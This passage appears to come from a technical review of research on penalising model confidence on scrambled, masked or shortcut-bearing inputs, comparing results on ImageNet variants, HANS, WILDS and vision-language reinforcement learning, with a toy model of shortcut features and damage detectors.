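The distance version can give a lower loss to a model that is confidently wrong about the scrambled image than to one that is unsure. The loss falls as the distance between the predictions on the intact and scrambled images grows. If the prediction on the intact image is 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, a uniform prediction on the scrambled image is at a distance of 0.78, while complete certainty in the second class is at a distance of 1.38.

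The table shows percent accuracy before and after adding the penalty to ViT-B/16. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Rand-Augment and AugMix are ordinary augmentation methods, which alter training images without changing their class.

| Training without the penalty | Penalty added | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
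|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Rotation, uniform labels | 77.6 → 78.2 | 6.7 → 7.0 | 50.8 → 52.4 | 20.3 → 21.4 |
| Rand-Augment | Rotation, uniform labels | 79.1 → 79.3 | 7.2 → 8.1 | 55.2 → 56.4 | 23.0 → 23.8 |
| AugMix | Rotation, uniform labels | 78.8 → 79.1 | 7.7 → 8.2 | 57.8 → 58.5 | 24.9 → 25.7 |
| Rand-Augment, 14 million images | Shuffling, distance | 84.4 → 84.5 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 67.2 → 68.0 | 38.7 → 39.6 |

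The gains are small, but they recur across training methods and remain with ten times as much pre-training data. For the last row, Qin and colleagues repeated the training four times and found standard deviations of at most 0.3 points. They did not repeat most of the other runs because training from scratch takes a lot of compute. Ordinary augmentation had a larger effect on corrupted images. AugMix alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 7.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the penalty alone.

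The improvement had exceptions, although the paper calls it consistent. Adding shuffling and the distance loss to Rand-Augment reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R by 0.4 points. Qin and colleagues recommend a third version of the penalty, which treats scrambled images as extra negative examples in contrastive learning. Contrastive learning pulls the internal representations of images from the same class together and pushes others apart. This version usually helped, but it reduced ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.6 points with the larger pre-training set.

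The gains did not come from the larger batches that result from adding scrambled images to each training step. When Qin and colleagues doubled the batch size without a penalty, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.0% on ImageNet and from 20.3% to 19.3% on ImageNet-R.

The model also showed no sign of mistaking valid but corrupted photographs for scrambled ones. With Rand-Augment, rotation and the distance loss, the gain on ImageNet-C was 0.7 points at the mildest level of corruption and 1.7 at the most severe. Such mistakes would probably have lowered accuracy at the severe levels, where the photographs look least like normal ones.

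Two other results suggest that the penalty changed more than the model's response to scrambling. Accuracy on scrambled images fell nearly to chance, whereas text models trained with the penalty still answered some damaged questions correctly. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the model chose texture 66.5% of the time with rotation and uniform labels, down from 71.7%. The patches in those images are in the right places, so the model was using shape more even when there was no scrambling to detect. Shinoda and colleagues found no comparable change in question answering.

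Qin and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their experiments don't show whether the image models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

### Softer targets for sentences with a known shortcut

Researchers already know some of the shortcuts that language inference models take, such as relying on words shared between the two sentences, which HANS tests for. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used this knowledge to reduce a model's confidence on ordinary, undamaged training examples, a method they called confidence regularisation.

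The method has four steps:

1. Train a small "biased" model that sees only features of the shortcut, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. Let β be the probability it gives to the right label of a training example. A high β means that the shortcut is enough to solve the example.
2. Train a normal BERT model, the teacher, and record its probabilities p for every training example.
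3. Flatten those probabilities according to β, so that the new target for label j is qⱼ = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β).
4. Train a second BERT model of the same size to reproduce the flattened targets.

Suppose the teacher predicts probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. If the shortcut helps little, with β = 0.3, the target becomes about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the shortcut is nearly enough to predict the answer, with β = 0.9, the target becomes about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.27. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, 1/(1−β), for each example. Unlike the penalty on damaged inputs, it keeps the teacher's top label the most probable unless β reaches 1. The second model therefore still learns the answer, but with less confidence when the shortcut was available.

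When word overlap was the known shortcut, accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed at 84.3%, and average accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1% over five runs. (The paper's text gives the gain as 7 points.) Almost all the improvement came from two of the three types of HANS example. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points where the hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words.

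Part of this gain did not depend on the flattening. When Utama and colleagues trained the second model on the teacher's unchanged probabilities, HANS accuracy still reached 64.4%, which accounts for 3.3 of the 8.0 points. The full method did better than either of its parts alone, so the information about the shortcut seems to matter.

An older method, product of experts, reached almost the same HANS accuracy, 69.2%, but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. It combines the main model's predictions with the biased model's during training, so the main model learns little from examples that can be solved with the shortcut. Confidence regularisation avoids most of that loss because every example still gives the main model an answer to learn.

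Calibration also improved. The expected calibration error on MNLI fell from 0.090 to 0.054 on genres that appear in the training data and from 0.085 to 0.056 on other genres. Both sets contain valid examples from the same dataset. Utama and colleagues did not report calibration error on HANS, but they showed that on one part of it the new model was less confident and its confident answers were more often right.

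A second version of the biased model saw only the hypothesis. This is closer to the check that Qin and colleagues ran on images, because the model has to rely on whatever information remains without the premise. It performs much better than guessing on MNLI but fails on MNLI-hard. MNLI-hard excludes the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right, so the failure follows from the design of the test and doesn't show that the same cues would fail on text from an ordinary new source. Regularising against these cues raised accuracy on the two parts of MNLI-hard from 76.8% to 78.3% and from 75.9% to 77.3%.

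The method worked less well where the shortcut solved most of the training data. Word overlap alone could solve almost 80% of QQP, a set of question pairs that may or may not be duplicates. The biased model gave the right label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most targets were nearly flat and the main model had little to learn from. Accuracy on QQP duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. On PAWS, which contains pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning, accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 9.8% to 19.8%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

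This is good evidence that lower confidence on selected examples can weaken a shortcut, but only when researchers can describe the shortcut in advance. The largest gain was on HANS, which tests for the same shortcut that the biased model used. Weakening a known shortcut is a narrower achievement than improving accuracy on new domains.

### Rewarding a different response when the image is masked

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Guo and colleagues applied a related idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They first analyzed 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter model. They attributed 67% of them to misreading the image, for example by attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle, and the rest to faulty reasoning, arithmetic or inconsistency.

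The model was trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates several responses to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. This procedure is called GRPO, and DAPO is a variant of it. Both reward correct answers without checking whether the model used the image to reach them.

Wang and colleagues added a term that compares how probable the same response is with the full image and with a masked copy, usually one in which 60% of the patches, chosen at random, are black. Training increases the average of

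ln [ p(response | question, image) / p(response | question, masked image) ]

over the model's own responses. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It serves the same purpose as d, the fall in the probability of an answer after damage, but it uses a ratio instead of a difference.

A confidence penalty reaches its optimum once the predictions are flat, but this ratio has no upper limit, so the objective keeps rewarding larger differences. A response with probability 0.9 on the full image and 0.3 on the masked one contributes 1.1, and if the second probability falls to 0.003, it contributes 5.7. Wang and colleagues' method trains the model to respond differently without the image rather than to be unsure. To keep training stable, they often added another term that keeps entropy low on both the full and the masked image, whereas a confidence penalty raises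 entropy on damaged inputs.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the paper's nine test columns. GRPO normally includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, and two rows show results without that term.

| Model | Training | Without masked-image term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |
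| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO, no tie to starting model | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, no tie to starting model | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO plus entropy term | 62.3 | 63.2 |

The paper's headline result is a relative gain of 4.4% to 17.5%. The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy term to stabilise the baseline, the advantage shrank from 8.1 points to 0.9. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained without the constraint keeping it close to its starting point, the advantage was only 0.2 points.

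The gains are also uneven. With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.9% to 89.8% on a test of counting objects, which accounts for about three-fifths of its average gain. Its average rose by 5.3 points on the tests that depend most on the image and by 1.0 on the others, which fits the purpose of the method. But the paper doesn't measure how unfamiliar each test is, so these results are weaker evidence about accuracy on new kinds of data than the ImageNet-R results.

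The penalty could make the model depend on irrelevant images. Wang and colleagues tested this by attaching an image of random noise to text-only questions and found little sign of harm. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 40.7% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model and fell from 50.8% to 50.6% for the larger one.

The more serious failure was collapse, in which models filled their responses with irrelevant words and numbers. Doubling the weight of the masked-image term from 0.02 to 0.04 reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO. The larger model collapsed at 0.02 unless a stabilising term was added, and masking the whole image made collapse faster. Wang and colleagues believe that the collapsed models increased the ratio in another way, by producing unpredictable text whose probability changes a great deal when the image changes. If so, they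 satisfied the objective without making better use of the image, much as a text model can satisfy the confidence penalty by detecting damage.

Several successors try to focus training on particular tokens. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates on the tokens whose probabilities depend most on the image, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It acknowledges that its measure of this dependence is affected by how the researchers damage the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) also works token by token, comparing the model's predictions for the next token with and without the image. *PRPO* (2026) argues that treating all tokens alike, as Wang and colleagues did, lets ordinary language outweigh the few tokens that carry visual information. It also argues that choosing tokens by a single measure risks amplifying noise.

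*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that hiding image patches reduced accuracy far more than adding noise did. Its method therefore trains the model to respond consistently under noise, but uses masked images to make it extract more from the patches that remain visible.

### Which differences could explain the result in question answering

The four methods differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between them cannot isolate a cause.

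| | Penalty in question answering | Scrambled photographs | Softer targets in language inference | Masked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the surviving or shortcut features fail on new data? | Untested | Probably, but the test lacks a control | Yes, on tests built to expose them | Not tested directly |
| Inputs that receive the penalty | Damaged | Damaged | Natural | Damaged |
| Stage of training | Fine-tuning | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning after pre-training |
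| Change in accuracy on new or harder tests | Between −44.3 and +0.8 F1 | Usually a gain of less than 2 points | +8.0 on HANS, about +1.5 on MNLI-hard | +0.2 to +3.0 points over stable baselines |

Penalising confidence on photographs with shuffled patches helped, even though such images do not occur naturally. Unnatural inputs, which Shinoda and colleagues blamed for their result, therefore cannot fully explain it. The large gain on HANS suggests that natural inputs may still be an advantage, but Utama and colleagues also knew which shortcut to counter and kept the right answer in every training target, and nobody has varied these factors separately.

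The timing of the penalty has better experimental support, because Qin and colleagues varied it while keeping the damage and the loss the same. With Rand-Augment, patch shuffling and uniform labels, adding the penalty only during pre-training raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 55.2% to 56.2% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 23.0% to 23.5%. Adding it only during fine-tuning made almost no difference, giving 55.3% and 23.0%. Shinoda and colleagues added their penalty only during fine-tuning, which may have been too late to change which features the model uses.

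A penalty applied only during fine-tuning can still improve accuracy. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, adding the penalty only at that stage raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 77.0%. With 14 million pre-training images and the distance loss, using the penalty only in fine-tuning gave gains of 0.7 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. Utama and colleagues also worked only with models that had finished pre-training. Timing made a difference in one image experiment, but the idea that it affected the text result is conjecture.

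The most plausible explanation is the reliability of the surviving features, but it is also the least tested. In SQuAD, a question's key words often appear near the answer, and a model can still use many of them after the question is shuffled. These words may be just as useful in a news article, in which case we shouldn't expect a penalty that discourages their use to improve accuracy there. Researchers could test this by training a model only on shuffled SQuAD and evaluating it on intact questions from SQuAD and the five new domains. They would also need to compare it with a normally trained model that has the same SQuAD score, perhaps one trained on fewer examples, to tell whether poor accuracy on the new domains came from unreliable features or from general weakness.

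The contrast in gains is smaller than it first appears because most of the image gains are around one point. The variation between seeds on SearchQA could easily have hidden a gain of that size, although the closer agreement between seeds on NewsQA would probably have revealed one. The text experiment therefore gives stronger evidence against large gains than against small ones, though F1 on extracted answers and accuracy on 1,000 image classes are different scales.

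The losses differ far more. The image classifiers lost at most 0.6 points, while RoBERTa lost 44 on Natural Questions. The masked-image method also produced severe losses, but Wang and colleagues could anticipate them because the training reward fell and entropy rose as the model collapsed. RoBERTa's score on SQuAD did not indicate its loss in advance.

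## Theory: when doubt and accuracy conflict, and when they agree

In the training experiments, the models seemed to lower the penalty by learning to recognise damage instead of relying on the evidence that the damage removed. A toy model shows that the penalised loss can be equally low with either approach.

### A shortcut with a damage detector

Suppose each text has one of two labels and contains two clues, a reliable one and a shortcut. The reliable clue points to the right label 90% of the time in every dataset. In the training data, the shortcut always points to the same label as the reliable clue, so it is also right 90% of the time, but on new data it is right only half the time. The perturbation removes the reliable clue and leaves the shortcut, much as shuffling a text removes its word order and leaves its vocabulary.

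The table compares three models that could result from training. On intact text, each gives a probability of 0.9 to the label its clue points to. The first uses the reliable clue, and its probability falls to 0.5 when that clue is missing. The second uses only the shortcut and is just as confident on damaged text as on intact text. The third also answers from the shortcut, but it has a detector that sets both probabilities to 0.5 when it recognises damaged text. The loss is the penalised loss with λ = 1, and d is the fall in the probability of the model's answer after the damage.

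| Model | Cross-entropy, intact text | Entropy, damaged text | Loss | d | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable clue | 0.325 | 0.693 | −0.368 | 0.4 | 90% |
| Shortcut | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Shortcut and detector | 0.325 | 0.693 | −0.368 | 0.4 | 50% |

If the network couldn't recognise damage, the penalty would favour the reliable clue, as hoped, because relying on the shortcut alone gives a higher loss. But a network that combines the shortcut with a damage detector reaches the same loss as one that uses the reliable clue. No model can go lower, because the cross-entropy can't fall below 0.325 when the clues are wrong 10% of the time, and the entropy can't exceed ln 2. Training could therefore end with either solution. A network that already relies on the shortcut only has to add the detector, which is probably a smaller change than switching to the reliable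 clue.

The same reasoning applies to any network flexible enough to separate damaged text from intact text, because such a network can minimise each term of the loss without affecting the other. The loss therefore does not require a network to change which features it uses, but the penalty may still cause such a change in real networks because they use the same weights for both terms. This seems to have happened in the image classifiers of Qin and colleagues.

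Accuracy can also fall in the toy model. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time on a new dataset and the detector wrongly flags three-quarters of the texts as damaged, accuracy falls from 80% to 57.5%, counting ties as coin tosses. When the model has to choose among hundreds of positions in a passage, a random guess among tied positions is almost always wrong, so false alarms could cause falls as large as RoBERTa's on Natural Questions and SearchQA.

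Reversing the reliable clue can distinguish the two models with the lowest loss, but removing it can't, since d is 0.4 for both. If an experimenter edits an intact text so that the clue points to the other label, the model that uses this clue changes its answer, while the model with the shortcut and detector keeps its answer at 0.9. Pham and colleagues made this kind of edit when they swapped the nouns in the Apollo question, but their classifier had ordinary training. Similar swaps on models trained with the penalty would help show which solution they had learned.

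### The sensitive-robust dilemma

The detector in the toy model is harmless as long as it never flags valid text as damaged. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model can't treat the two kinds of input very differently. It uses image classifiers trained to be unsure on outliers, which are pictures of things outside the classifier's list of classes. Its shifted inputs, meaning valid inputs from a changed source, are pictures of things on the list with noise added.

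Their theorem uses the disparity discrepancy, D, to measure how differently a class of models can treat shifted inputs and outliers. Two models' disagreement on an input is the total variation distance between their predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when no label has positive probability in both. D is the largest amount by which any pair of models in the class can disagree more, on average, on the shifted inputs than on the outliers.

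If D is small, two models that agree on outliers must nearly agree on shifted inputs as well. Now let one of the two be a model that gives uniform predictions everywhere. Any model that matches it on outliers must then be close to uniform on shifted inputs, where it ought to be confident. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for K classes:

E[−ln p(y | x)] ≥ C − √2 × E[√(L(x̃) − ln K)] − 2D

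The left side is the average cross-entropy on shifted inputs x. On the right, L(x̃) is the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the model's prediction on an outlier x̃, which is what training with uniform target labels minimises. Its lowest value is ln K, so the middle term is zero when the predictions on outliers are uniform. The constant C depends on the labels and the class of models. If every picture has one certain label and the class includes a model with uniform predictions, the proof gives C = 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes.

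Suppose D is zero and there are ten classes. If the model gives one class 0.91 on every outlier and the others 0.01 each, the bound is −1.12, which has no effect because cross-entropy is never negative. If it gives one class 0.19 and the others 0.09 each, the bound rises to 0.55. For uniform predictions, it reaches 0.8. So the smallest possible error on shifted inputs rises as the model becomes less confident on outliers.

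The bound matters only when D is small enough, and with ten classes it disappears once D reaches 0.4. A class of models that includes good damage detectors can have a D close to 1, because two of its models can both give uniform predictions on outliers and still disagree completely on valid inputs. The toy detector therefore avoids the dilemma. Zhang and colleagues argue, with examples, that D is limited in practice because some outliers look very much like valid images. But D is an average over all outliers, so it could still be 0.9 if one outlier in ten were indistinguishable from a shifted input and the rest were easy to recognise. They did not estimate D for their own data.

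The bound also concerns cross-entropy rather than accuracy. A ten-class model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.44 on every shifted input would have a cross-entropy of 0.82, which satisfies the bound at its strictest. It would still classify every one of those inputs correctly if the remaining probability were spread evenly over the other nine classes. Under certain conditions, the theorem implies that doubt will spread to valid inputs, but not that answers will become wrong.

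### What happened to noisy images

Many answers did become wrong in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers on a collection of outliers with uniform target labels. They measured accuracy on test images with added Gaussian noise, and the share of new outliers wrongly accepted at a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of valid images. The "decoupled" columns show results for their proposed remedy. All figures are percentages.

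| Valid images | Training outliers | Noisy accuracy, no penalty | Uniform targets | Decoupled | Outliers missed, no penalty | Uniform targets | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 87.4 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 42.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 42.0 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 56.0 | 45.5 | 56.3 | 74.6 | 22.3 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 56.2 | 74.6 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
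| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 49.1 |

The largest drop in accuracy was about 15 points, on CIFAR-10 with outliers from ImageNet-RC, a set of shrunken ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on clean images never fell by a full point, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem, just as checking only SQuAD scores would have missed RoBERTa's collapse. On ImageNet-200, uniform targets barely reduced accuracy, but they also barely improved outlier detection. That fits the theorem, because its bound is weaker for a model that is still fairly confident on outliers.

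Reducing the weight of the penalty limited the loss of accuracy while keeping most of the improvement in outlier detection. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, the smallest weight cut the share of missed outliers from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight 1,000 times larger cut missed outliers only a little further, to 5.6%, but raised the error rate to 18.5%.

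Results for 15 kinds of corruption suggest why the answers became wrong. After training with ImageNet-RC outliers, the CIFAR-10 error rate rose from 42% to 82% under glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass. It hardly changed under motion blur (19% to 20%) and fell slightly under altered contrast. Under JPEG compression, the error rate rose from 19% to 41% after training with TIN-597 outliers, but only to 21% with ImageNet-RC. The effect of a corruption therefore varied with the outliers, whereas a general effect of doubt should raise errors under the same corruptions whichever outliers the researchers used. The pattern looks more like false alarms, in which certain corruptions happen to resemble a surface trace in a particular set of outliers. This is a guess, because nobody examined what the classifiers had learned to detect.

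Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence with energy-based training, which separates valid images from outliers by a score computed from the logits. The method doesn't require uniform predictions on outliers, but they argue that gradient descent tends to produce them anyway, because it pushes an outlier's largest logits down the most. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, the method raised the average entropy from 0.11 to 1.05 nats with ImageNet-RC outliers, but only to 0.14 with TIN-597.

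### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Their remedy lets the classifier mark an input as unfamiliar without making its class probabilities more even. The network produces a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Dividing each number by the total gives the ordinary class probabilities, and a larger total means a more concentrated distribution. Outputs of 180, 10 and 10 give the same class probabilities as 18, 1 and 1, namely 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but the smaller total indicates more uncertainty about whether those probabilities apply to this input. Zhang and colleagues call this distributional uncertainty.

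One loss term raises distributional uncertainty on outliers by a set margin, and another keeps the class probabilities on those outliers close to their values before fine-tuning. Accuracy on noisy inputs stayed within one percentage point of that of the classifier trained without the penalty, and the share of missed outliers fell in every case.

The drawback is that the model's ordinary confidence on nonsense stays high. A text classifier trained this way might still give the shuffled Apollo question 0.96 and attach a separate warning that the input is unfamiliar. A program that reads only the 0.96 would not benefit. The method avoids the penalty's harm, but it gives no reason to expect better accuracy on new data than ordinary training, and its gains in the table are all below one point.

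A further test shows that the two aims conflict when both depend on the same probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained with uniform targets and added the term that holds class probabilities fixed, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images recovered from 72.6% to 87.4%, but the share of missed outliers rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. These figures come from their table, although they write in the text that accuracy did not improve substantially. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to classifiers with a separate output for detecting outliers, because that output can change without affecting the answer probabilities.

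### Calibration in several domains at once

Training a model to doubt invalid inputs may not help it with valid ones, but requiring it to be calibrated in each of several domains can. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) study this requirement in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something whose link to illness differs between hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays. If 90% are ill in both, that is some evidence that it relies on features whose link to illness is stable across hospitals.

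They prove a strong version of this for linear classifiers on a simple class of problems. The label is 0 or 1, and given the label, every feature follows a normal distribution. That distribution is the same in every domain for stable features and varies for spurious ones. If there are d spurious features and the classifier is perfectly calibrated in more than 2d training domains, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. The domains have to differ enough from one another, but domains chosen at random almost always do.

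A case with one spurious feature shows how the proof works. The classifier adds up its features into a score. Let m be the gap between the average scores of the two labels in a domain, and v the variance of the score within each label. If the scores within each label are normally distributed, the true log-odds of the label rise by m/v for each unit of score. A logistic classifier's predicted log-odds rise by 1 for each unit, so it can be calibrated in that domain only if m = v.

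Suppose the stable features contribute 1 to both m and v. A spurious feature with gap μ, variance σ² and weight w then gives

m = 1 + wμ  and  v = 1 + w²σ²

With w = 0, the classifier is calibrated in every domain. With w = 1, it is also calibrated in a domain where μ and σ² are both 1 (m = v = 2) and in one where both are 2 (m = v = 3), so checking calibration in only these two domains would not reveal that it uses the spurious feature. In a third domain, with μ = −1 and σ² = 1, the classifier with w = 1 has m = 0 and v = 2. Its scores contain no information about the label, but it still reports high confidence for many inputs. Only w = 0 gives a calibrated classifier in all three domains.

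Wald and colleagues prove a similar result for regression in which some features cause the outcome. A model that is calibrated in enough domains must give the causal features their true weights.

The proofs make demanding assumptions, including linearity, normal distributions, unlimited data and perfect calibration. The analysis also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that a domain affects the label only through the observed features. A language model represents text with hundreds of numbers or more, and if many of them were spurious, the theorem would require more labelled domains than most tasks have. Wald and colleagues regard their theory as a motivation for the method rather than a full justification.

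As in a single domain, a model that reports the same base rate for every input can be perfectly calibrated but useless, so training must also reward accuracy.

### Experiments with several domains

Wald and colleagues first tested the idea on coloured images of handwritten digits, where colour helps predict the label in the training domains but is misleading in the test domain. Across 300 models trained in three ways, average calibration error across the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the test domain.

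They then compared three ways of improving calibration on real datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests for distribution shift. The simplest pools data from all domains and fits one increasing function to correct the model's confidence. A stricter version fits the function to reduce the error in the worst domain. The third, CLOvE, trains the top layers of the network with a penalty on calibration error in each domain. The table gives percent accuracy for models that began with ordinary training.

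| Dataset | Before | Pooled function | Worst-domain function | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW: land use in satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue from an unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, by demographic group | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

CivilComments is the closest to the experiments on damaged text, because its classifier is a BERT model. Most of its gain probably did not come from better features. An increasing function leaves the order of the predictions intact, so in a task with two labels, it can improve accuracy only by moving the cut-off between them. The pooled function alone accounts for 13.3 of the 16.7 points. The test also measures performance across groups of people rather than on a new source of text. (The paper's table labels the figure as average accuracy over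 groups, while its text describes an improvement in the worst case.)

The results on FMoW and Camelyon17 are better evidence that calibration across domains can help on new domains. CLOvE, which can change how the network combines its features, beat both recalibration functions by at least four points on these datasets. But the gain on Camelyon17 is uncertain because the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs.

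### A shared bound, and its limits

Wald and colleagues needed labelled data from several domains. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, derived an upper bound on both classification error and calibration error on new data that uses only the original domain. For calibration, the bound has this form:

calibration error on new data ≤ calibration error on original data + d/σ + Δ + sampling error

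Here d is the number of features, and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature is scaled to a variance of 1. The value of σ is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. The term Δ is the lowest combined error any single model could reach on both kinds of data. The bound suggests that training should improve calibration on the original data and encourage varied features.

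The bound guarantees very little numerically. With every variance scaled to 1, the singular values average 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1 and d/σ is at least d. The error on the left is a squared difference between probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the inequality would hold for any model. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems quite loose for models with many features. The proof also assumes that each feature has the same distribution in both domains, that every pair of features is jointly normal, and that the model adds up separate functions of single features.

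Despite its name, the bound on classification error can't guarantee accuracy. Its left side is the squared error plus a measure of how decisive the calibrated predictions are, minus 1, which equals the calibration error according to the paper's own breakdown of the squared error. On balanced data with two labels, a model that always assigns each label a probability of 0.5 has no calibration error but is no more accurate than chance.

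The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions. Before fine-tuning, CLIP had an average accuracy of 58.4% and an ECE of 0.074 on the shifted sets. Ordinary fine-tuning worsened both, to 57.5% and 0.219. Their method, CaRot, reached 62.6% and 0.079, which shows that accuracy and calibration on new data can both improve over ordinary fine-tuning.

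Switching from ordinary fine-tuning to a contrastive loss, as in CLIP's original training, raised accuracy to 59.4% and cut ECE to 0.184. Adding soft targets had a larger effect, raising accuracy to 62.3% and cutting ECE to 0.077. CaRot gets these targets, which vary from image to image, from the predictions of a slowly changing average of the model's own weights. The term that encourages varied features added another 0.3 points of accuracy but slightly worsened ECE. Because the averaged model starts out as the original CLIP, the soft targets also keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. This alone may explain their effect, without the bound.

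Uniform softening helped less. Label smoothing gave an ECE of 0.126 and an accuracy of 59.6%. Temperature scaling worsened CaRot's calibration on the shifted sets, raising its ECE from 0.079 to 0.093, because the best temperature for ImageNet was wrong for those sets.

### Two different demands on confidence

These results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Zhang and colleagues analysed uniform doubt on inputs that have no right answer, whereas Wald and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, analysed confidence on inputs that have one. Calibration is undefined for inputs with no right answer, since there is no outcome to compare with the confidence.

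In the toy model, the penalty gives the same loss to the model that uses the reliable clue and to the one with a shortcut and a detector. Suppose the developer also has labelled data from a second domain, in which the shortcut is right 70% of the time. There, the model with the shortcut still reports 0.9, so its confidence is too high by 0.2, while the model that uses the reliable clue remains calibrated. Calibration in both domains therefore distinguishes the two models. Part of the benefit comes from having the second domain, because ordinary training on both would also favour the reliable clue wherever the two clues disagree.

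A model can meet both demands if it can tell damaged inputs from valid ones in every domain. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers a case where no model in the class can do this. In question answering, a RoBERTa model could surely learn to tell a web page about drawing software from a SQuAD passage with shuffled sentences, so a large D was possible and the theorem did not make a loss inevitable. The problem seems to have been that SQuAD contained no such web pages to learn from.

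Labelled questions from a few other sources would address both weaknesses. Cross-entropy on intact passages from those sources would penalize a detector for flagging them as damaged, and checking calibration separately on each source could expose a shortcut that works only on SQuAD. The five datasets that Shinoda and colleagues used for testing would be enough for a first experiment, with three added to training and two held out.

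## What the penalty does to calibration

Whether the penalty improves calibration on damaged text depends on which answers count as right. With ordinary training, BERT scored 83.9 F1 on SQuAD passages with shuffled sentences. The penalty used for this damage was too weak to make BERT's predictions almost uniform, but suppose a stronger one had done so and left the same spans slightly more probable than the rest. With 384 start and 384 end positions, each span would have a probability of about 1 in 147,000. BERT would still score 83.9 out of 100 against the original SQuAD answers, so it would be underconfident by about 0.84.

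People scored 53.2 on the same passages. If confidence should reflect what a reader can work out from the text, it should be around 0.53, so a uniform prediction is still too low, but by less. When the question was missing, people scored 0.1, so a uniform prediction is almost exactly right by the human standard.

### Two standards for damaged text

Under the original-label standard, the right answer is the one that was right before the damage. Any surviving feature that predicts this answer is good evidence, and a model should be as confident as that evidence justifies. Under the human standard, a model should be no more confident than a careful reader would be. The two standards conflict whenever a model can infer more from damaged text than people can.

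Shinoda and colleagues' penalised models had confidence close to zero at maximum entropy, so F1 roughly measures how underconfident they were against the original answers. For RoBERTa, the gap ranged from 0.07 with the question deleted to 0.17 with the sentences shuffled. BERT's largest gap was 0.22, with function words deleted. These figures are approximate because F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

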